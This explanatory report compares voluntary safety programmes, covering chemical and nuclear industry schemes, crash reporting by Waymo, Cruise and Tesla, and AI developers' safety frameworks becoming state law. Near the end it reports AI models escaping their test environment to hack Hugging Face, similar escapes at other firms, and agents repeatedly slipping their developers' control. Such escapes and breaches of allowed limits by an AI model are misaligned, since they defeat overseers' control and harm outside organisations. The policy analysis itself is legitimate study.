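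It is hard to measure whether voluntary programmes prevent regulation, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed if firms had done nothing. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz avoided this problem in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) by using survey experiments, in which they controlled what people heard about an industry's efforts. They found that modest programmes weakened support for strict rules only when nearly every company took part.

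By that standard, the real programmes should have done little to forestall laws. Only 13% of the invited firms joined 33/50, and fewer than 10% of the chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample belonged to Responsible Care. Participation looks much higher when measured by volume, since the chemical association's members produced most of the industry's output. An industry lobbyist would naturally quote the share of output. The experiments gave people the participation rate, but most voters never hear one, so the effect outside a survey could be larger or smaller.

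There is little other evidence on whether private action changes voters' minds. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes the work by Malhotra and colleagues, which covered six environmental issues, as a notable exception in research that had generally not addressed the question. Their result supports the idea that voluntary programmes can weaken demand for a law, but no study described here shows that such a programme stopped a law from passing.

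### What the more effective programmes had

Reviews of voluntary programmes have mostly been unenthusiastic. Nicole Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found disappointing results, which they linked partly to weak goals, according to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). Some participants took credit for joining without really pursuing the goals. A 2007 article in Resources reviewed case studies and found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. It concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to recommend where society wants major changes in behaviour.

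Nuclear power offers the most encouraging comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

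| Programme | What outsiders could check | Who could penalise a firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Emissions, but the code set no limits | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Members improved no faster than others |
| 33/50 | Emissions of the 17 chemicals it targeted | No one for missing a target, but the EPA inspected the same firms | Probably lower emissions; size disputed |
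| Greenhouse gas registry, original rules | Fuel use, filed with another agency | No one | Reported cuts while emissions rose |
| Nuclear power institute | Plant safety, through government inspections | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Lower accident risk, according to Rees |

The results seem to depend on whether the independent data measured what companies had promised. Such data existed in all four cases, so its existence alone cannot explain the results. The 33/50 targets used quantities that factories already had to report, so a company that missed its target could not easily hide the failure. Responsible Care members promised good management, which emissions data could neither confirm nor refute. The registry let companies choose their own measure.

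The threat of penalties could come from outside a programme's own rules. The 33/50 programme had no penalties, but the agency that ran it could inspect participants' factories and take participants to court. The nuclear institute likewise relied on a regulator with the power to close a plant. In his article for Tuck, King concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and need clear and impartial evaluation.

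Without that evaluation, a regulatory threat was not enough to make companies improve. Companies in the greenhouse gas registry faced strong regulatory pressure and responded by reporting selectively. When outsiders cannot check a firm's promise, the threat of a law gives the firm a reason to improve its image rather than its performance, because that is usually cheaper.

Four programmes are too few to separate these factors properly, and the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition between them. King and Lenox also point out that the chemical industry was among the most closely measured in a country with elaborate public reporting rules. They add that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

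## Crash data and safety claims in the self-driving car industry

Companies that make self-driving cars must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, and companies that run robotaxis also need permits to operate. Beyond that, they choose what to tell the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes detailed comparisons between its cars and human drivers. Cruise, a General Motors company, left a crucial fact out of its account to regulators. Tesla reports its crashes but has asked NHTSA to keep parts of the reports confidential.

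### What companies have to report

In June 2021 NHTSA served 108 companies with a Standing General Order on crash reporting, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in a Waymo robotaxi. It also covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. The order applies to a crash if the system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before.

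The Verge Today, citing Reuters, reported that after the 2024 election President Trump's transition team was considering abolishing the order as a favour to Tesla. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it from June 2025, according to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

| Type of crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
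| A tow truck removes a car with driver assistance, but the crash meets no other criterion | Report | No report |
| Minor crash of a fully automated car | Report every crash monthly | Report only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the striking |

NHTSA argued that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although its own follow-up often began several days later. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the changes dropped some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

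In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supported the request. Companies were still filing reports that autumn.

The agency estimates that complying with the relaxed order takes the entire industry 19,208 hours of work a year, down from 31,319. The new total equals about ten full-time jobs, so the paperwork can hardly give any company much of an advantage over its rivals. Companies have more reason to care about what the reports reveal.

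### Why companies guard their crash data

A report to NHTSA contains far less information than the recordings engineers use to find out why a car crashed or nearly crashed. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why companies rarely share those recordings. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations, half of them carmakers or their suppliers and half specialists in autonomous driving.

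The interviewees did not think privacy was a serious obstacle to sharing data, since companies already blur the faces of people their cameras film. Some regarded privacy as an excuse. They also did not doubt that sharing would help. One described test cars from many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and collecting the same data over and over.

They were more worried about giving away what their companies had learned. One engineer's team had learned to find serious collisions with cyclists and motorcyclists in its recordings by looking for a person lying on the ground. A rival that saw how the team had selected and labelled its data could copy the idea without doing the work. The data could also reveal the company's sensor design, its unreleased prototypes, and the situations in which its software failed. Some recordings showed drivers breaking the law, which raised awkward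 questions about legal liability.

Finding and labelling this material is expensive. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people annotating data. Another interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem would be the first to reach the market. Sharing the data would impose proprietary costs of the kind in Verrecchia's model, which resemble AI companies' commercial reasons for safety hoarding.

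The study shows what employees believe about secrecy, which may differ from its actual effects. Many thought their own company led in some important kind of safety knowledge, but these companies can't all have been far ahead. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, so their participants may have been unusually willing to talk, and the sample represents a Western view of the industry.

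Several interviewees were more willing to share data with universities, which would improve their company's reputation while revealing little to competitors. Another suggestion was federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model on their own data without sharing the data itself. Both approaches are meant to let the public benefit from safety knowledge without giving away its commercial value.

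### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

A crash rate is much safer to publish than a recording, because it shows how well a car drives without revealing how it does so. Outsiders cannot calculate this rate from the reports to NHTSA alone, because the order covers only crashes and not how far the cars have driven. In September 2024, Waymo launched a website that gave its driverless mileage in each city, much of it new to the public, as The Verge Today reported. Waymo hoped this openness would improve public opinion of self-driving cars, which polls showed was worsening.

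By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares these cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
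| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These rates include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The serious-injury figure rests on about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark would predict 58.

Much of the argument about these results concerns the benchmark. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, leaving out motorways. It then makes two adjustments.

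Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. The correction is reasonable, but 32% is a national estimate and the true figure may vary between cities. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

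The other adjustment allows for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the city centre, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does half its driving in the centre, a fair benchmark is 4. A Waymo rate of 2 is 50% below that benchmark, but only 33% below the unadjusted average. Waymo publishes the mileage data behind this adjustment, so other researchers can check it.

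The human benchmark strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own crash rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. This makes it the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes today's roads safer, but not for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver. Waymo says there is no public data for that comparison. It has worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with people driving the latest car models. The company also cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

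### Who has checked the figures

The journal Traffic Injury Prevention has published three peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers on the company's method and earlier results. The most recent covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total, so reviewers have examined the method but not the latest numbers. However, Waymo provides files that link each crash it counts to the corresponding federal report, which makes the results much easier to check than an ordinary corporate claim.

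In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published its own study. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This strongly supports the general claim that Waymo's cars crash less. The institute is independent of Waymo, although its chief research officer had already praised the company's openness in a statement that Waymo displays on its website.

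The results by city are harder to reconcile. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo's own injury figures show the largest reduction. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the good overall result. The institute's crash rate for Waymo is nearly twice the company's injury-crash rate, so the institute probably counted some milder crashes as well. Both sets of figures can be right, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the choice of crashes and benchmark.

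Other critics focus on what the data omit. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

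The relaxed federal order may have created another small gap in crash reporting. Waymo says it must still report every crash in which someone alleges an injury. But as NHTSA describes the new rules, a company may not have to report a crash in which another car bumps a robotaxi from behind if the damage is below $1,000 and nobody goes to hospital, even if a passenger complains of a sore neck. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. If companies stopped reporting the mildest ones, later injury rates would look slightly better even if the driving had not changed.

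A crash rate also does not count harm that involves no collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that self-driving car companies must quickly fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that delays an ambulance could cause a patient's death without changing any figure on Waymo's website.

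### Cruise's incomplete account

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company left the dragging out of its account to regulators. Cruise lost its permits and faced penalties, and its robotaxi business later ended.

The omission concealed information from the officials who decided whether Cruise could operate. A company may lose some public trust if a journalist finds that it left an unflattering figure off its website. But a regulator that finds a gap in an accident report has reason to doubt the company's other reports too, including those that support its permits.

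Lyon and Maxwell's model of audits helps explain why this was such a bad gamble. A company caught hiding bad news could lose its whole business. If that loss would be 100 times what the company gains by hiding the news, hiding it is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below 1%. For a serious crash on a public street, the chance is probably higher than that.

The omission may not have been the only reason for Cruise's collapse. Sandhaus and colleagues mention that the company reduced its fleet in 2023 because of more than one incident, so there were wider concerns about its cars. A complete account of the October crash might also have cost Cruise its permits, at least for a time. The case is good evidence that misleading a regulator is dangerous, but it doesn't show that candor would have saved an equally troubled company.

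### Tesla's redacted reports

Tesla also publishes favourable safety statistics. It says that cars using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, disputes this claim in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) and accuses the company of using lax methods that understate crashes. It also calculates from federal reports that crashes have recently grown faster than the distance driven. Some of that increase may have come from more city driving, which rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports within a year.

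Even if the crash rate for Full Self-Driving were calculated correctly, it would not be comparable with Waymo's. It measures the combined performance of the software and a human who is supposed to correct its mistakes, whereas Waymo's rate covers cars with no human driver.

The federal reports could help outsiders judge how the software contributed to a crash, but Tesla has withheld important parts of them from the public. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and found that redactions still limited what the public could learn.

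Sandhaus and colleagues heard two worries from the industry that could plausibly explain withholding crash descriptions. A description of a failure could show competitors where the software is weak, and it could help injured people sue. The commercial worry seems less persuasive for a short crash summary than for the detailed recordings the interviewees were discussing. Waymo has a commercial lead to protect, yet it bases its comparison on public federal records. The legal worry may matter more to Tesla, because a crash involving driver assistance raises the question of whether the driver or the software is to blame.

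At least some descriptions of Tesla's robotaxi crashes have become public, while the company continues to redact its reports on driver assistance. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new reports about Tesla's automated vehicles, including one on a collision that the filing attributed to a remote operator. A federal report on a September 2026 crash in Dallas also has a readable summary. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour with two passengers, one of whom later reported seeking medical care.

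Tesla has been equally guarded about its new robotaxi, the Cybercab. NHTSA asked the company 21 questions about the vehicle. Tesla maintains that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, but the public version of its answers contains no information, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA can presumably read the full answers, so Tesla, unlike Cruise, is withholding the information only from the public.

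Several journalists, including Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, are trying to piece together information about the deaths despite the redactions. Readers who learn that a company has hidden the cause of a fatal crash may assume the worst, and unravelling is supposed to begin with that assumption.

### Did openness pay?

Waymo has grown rapidly while publishing its data. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. But the growth began well before the website. Waymo's published total of driverless miles had already tripled, from 7.1 million in its December 2023 safety report to 22.2 million when the website launched. Waymo also had one less competitor after Cruise lost its permits following the October 2023 crash. Passengers may have chosen Waymo because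 its cars were available and pleasant to use, without looking at a crash rate.

It is equally hard to credit the data with winning permits, since Cruise had permits too until the dragging incident. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) describes how Waymo uses its figures to win over new cities. The figures may well make it easier for officials to defend a decision to let robotaxis in, but no study has compared how regulators treat more and less open companies with similar safety records.

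Openness has not obviously earned Waymo lighter rules either. The 2025 changes reduced reporting for every company, but The Verge Today, in an article that linked the rule's troubles to Tesla, expected them to have a big effect on only one. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to file tow-away reports, but Waymo still does.

The simplest explanation for Waymo's openness is that it has good results. Publishing a low crash rate does Waymo little harm because the rate reveals almost nothing about its software, but publishing would hurt a company with a high rate. This makes it difficult to learn from Waymo whether openness causes success. A company could become safe, grow because its cars work well, and publish its data because they are flattering, even if publishing them contributes very little to its growth.

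Waymo has nevertheless taken some risk by updating the figures regularly and letting outsiders trace individual crashes. If its crash rate rose, people would notice either the worse figures or that Waymo had stopped publishing them. Unravelling predicts that other companies with good records will follow, because every company subject to the federal order has crash data and outsiders know it. But the order does not require them to publish comparable mileage, so a company can still stay silent or choose its own statistic.

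Waymo may benefit most from rules that do not yet exist. In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, also lists a plan to seek comment on repeatable tests of self-driving systems and on metrics to predict and track their safety. Waymo's comparisons follow a checklist of research practices that is on its way to becoming an international standard. If NHTSA adopted similar metrics, Waymo would have years of experience with them and its competitors might have to catch up. If the agency put more weight on how cars behave around ambulances and fire engines, Waymo's low crash rate would help it much less.

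## How AI companies' safety pledges became law

Lawmakers have already turned frontier AI companies' safety promises into law, whereas federal rules for self-driving cars that resemble Waymo's research methods are still only a possibility. Three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to have a safety framework, which leading companies were already writing voluntarily. The European Union has also built its code for these developers around such a framework.

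### From the White House to three state laws

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers before release, partly by inviting outsiders to attack them (red-teaming). They also promised to reward people who report flaws, publish reports on what the models can do, and protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are all a thief needs to run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

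Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise. Safety frameworks addressed that gap. Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

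Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had just released theirs. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders and completed it six months late. The article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

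The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice, published a month earlier, gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance another way.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after an unusual intervention against it by eight of the state's members of Congress (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois modelled its act substantially on the other two, according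 to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| Step | Who signed, or whom it binds | Main promise or duty | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models, protect weights, report capabilities and risks | None |
| Company frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company that writes one | Match safeguards to dangerous capabilities | None |
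| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a framework and follow it | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | Write a framework with prescribed contents and follow it | None under the code, but fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
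| New York's RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit; framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

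California's law defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so most of the duties don't apply to small companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models in all three states.

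### How far companies kept the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each taken word for word from the original text. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every test, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

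| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| Above 70% | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%) |
| 50% to 70% | Amazon and Meta (67%), IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50%) |
| 30% to 50% | Cohere (43%), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37%) |
| Below 30% | Apple (13%) |

The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. That is odd, because a reward works only if people know about it. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of the companies made no such models and got full marks automatically.

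Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. No company passed the test on helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of compliance, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero. Secrecy about security can be sensible, but at least one company passed each of the three tests on model weights, so some disclosure was possible. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights means little for them.

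The scoring was generous in other places. Meta passed the child-protection test because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for those that signed in September, although Inflection, which signed in July, scored only 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. As with the EPA's 33/50 programme, high scores may reflect which companies chose to sign rather than what signing changed.

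### From a company policy to a statute

The duty to publish a framework and follow it changed considerably before it became law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up.

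The Seoul commitments contained a similar clause. Companies would set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The EU code kept the idea and lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they wrote into their own frameworks.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it. The law lists ten subjects for the framework to cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and outside assessment. But the company only has to describe its approach to each subject, and nothing on the list requires it to promise to stop.

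Suppose a company's policy says it will pause training if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and adequate safeguards are not ready. Under SB 53, the company can keep this commitment, but California's attorney general could then seek a fine if the company broke it. The company could instead promise that senior managers will review the model and choose appropriate safeguards. That promise would probably also satisfy the law, and it would be very hard to break.

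The law makes it harder to change a framework quietly. A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists prohibited statements and unreported incidents among the violations that can lead to a fine.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this design. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them choose their own methods, requires them to disclose their evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. The evidence can then inform later laws. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the result, one to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California agency that receives incident reports.

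### Who had to change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each been publishing and revising frameworks for at least a year and a half when SB 53 took effect, so they had to do little to meet its requirement to have one. The frameworks at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were about eleven months old.

Of these companies, xAI probably had the most to change. Its finished framework, published in August 2025, barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Nobody could fine xAI for this at the time, but since January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to seek a penalty for a similar breach.

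Some duties were new to everyone. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and large developers must set up anonymous internal channels for such reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and other legal guides.

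The early companies had only a small head start, because a published policy is easy to copy. Gallagher notes that the leading frameworks share a common structure. The Seoul commitments also gave slower companies a reason to write frameworks long before any state required them. Testing and monitoring are much harder to copy than a document, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for either, so a late starter can comply by writing a modest framework. Such a law seems unlikely to move many customers from one company to another.

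Readiness did not determine which companies supported the law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it, although both had published frameworks in 2023.

The Illinois audits may make experience more valuable, because a company will have to show an outside auditor that it follows its framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws. But developers have until 2028 to prepare.

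### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

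OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

That same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after "a material increase in performance", but it first said that its evaluations of the older model applied. It later said it had also run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been using an unannounced new model.

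Failing to follow a published framework violates SB 53, so either episode could have led to a fine, though none is publicly known. The accusations come from one watchdog group, and both depend on how one reads the company's own wording. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

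In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed to define those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

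The request may well have been sincere, but it also suited OpenAI. A few days earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. A law requiring monitoring would make competitors take on a similar overhead, much as Tesco wanted every shop to observe the age limit it already enforced.

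California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

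The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Both laws are much older than SB 53, and neither depends on its definition of an incident. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the accusation that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive. If the state wins on that point, a broken safety promise could be expensive even where SB 53 does not apply.

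### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy calls for regular risk reports and public plans for safety work. It also separates the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs from those it plans to adopt itself.

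Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, so one company that stops alone may reduce it very little. Anthropic says such a company would also fall behind, letting less careful developers set the pace, and would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

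Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". The people who decided whether a model had crossed a threshold knew that saying yes could force a ruinous delay. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise to act on bad results can make a company less willing to find them, and a weaker promise might lead to more candid reports.

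The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that the revision shows the weakness of leaving the decision to the company. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to revise it. The article concedes that a rigid rule may suit AI badly and that Anthropic could be partly right about its rivals, but argues that the firm that profits from a release should not be the only one with the power to stop it. The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

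People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, Karnofsky says the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but admits that people could easily think the company had bound itself. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier explanation of such policies, which said a company would delay development "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read that as depending on what competitors did.

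In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's credible commitment to slow down should lead its rivals to do the same. Anthropic had a pause clause for 29 months, and its rivals did not slow down. But this is a poor test of the model, because a promise with an escape clause may never have been credible to competitors.

Other companies had already made their commitments depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must disclose publicly that it has done so. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. Anthropic's revision therefore brought its policy closer to those of its competitors.

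OpenAI's framework also contained a stop clause, which required the company to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its model Astra approached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the model Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The clause was less demanding than it sounded, because it allowed OpenAI to continue development once it had specified those safeguards.

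### Does the law teach companies to promise less?

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise only what it is certain to do, and to word the promise vaguely. xAI and OpenAI were both accused of breaking their frameworks. xAI had set a numerical limit, and anyone could see that its coding model exceeded it, whereas OpenAI could argue about what its wording meant.

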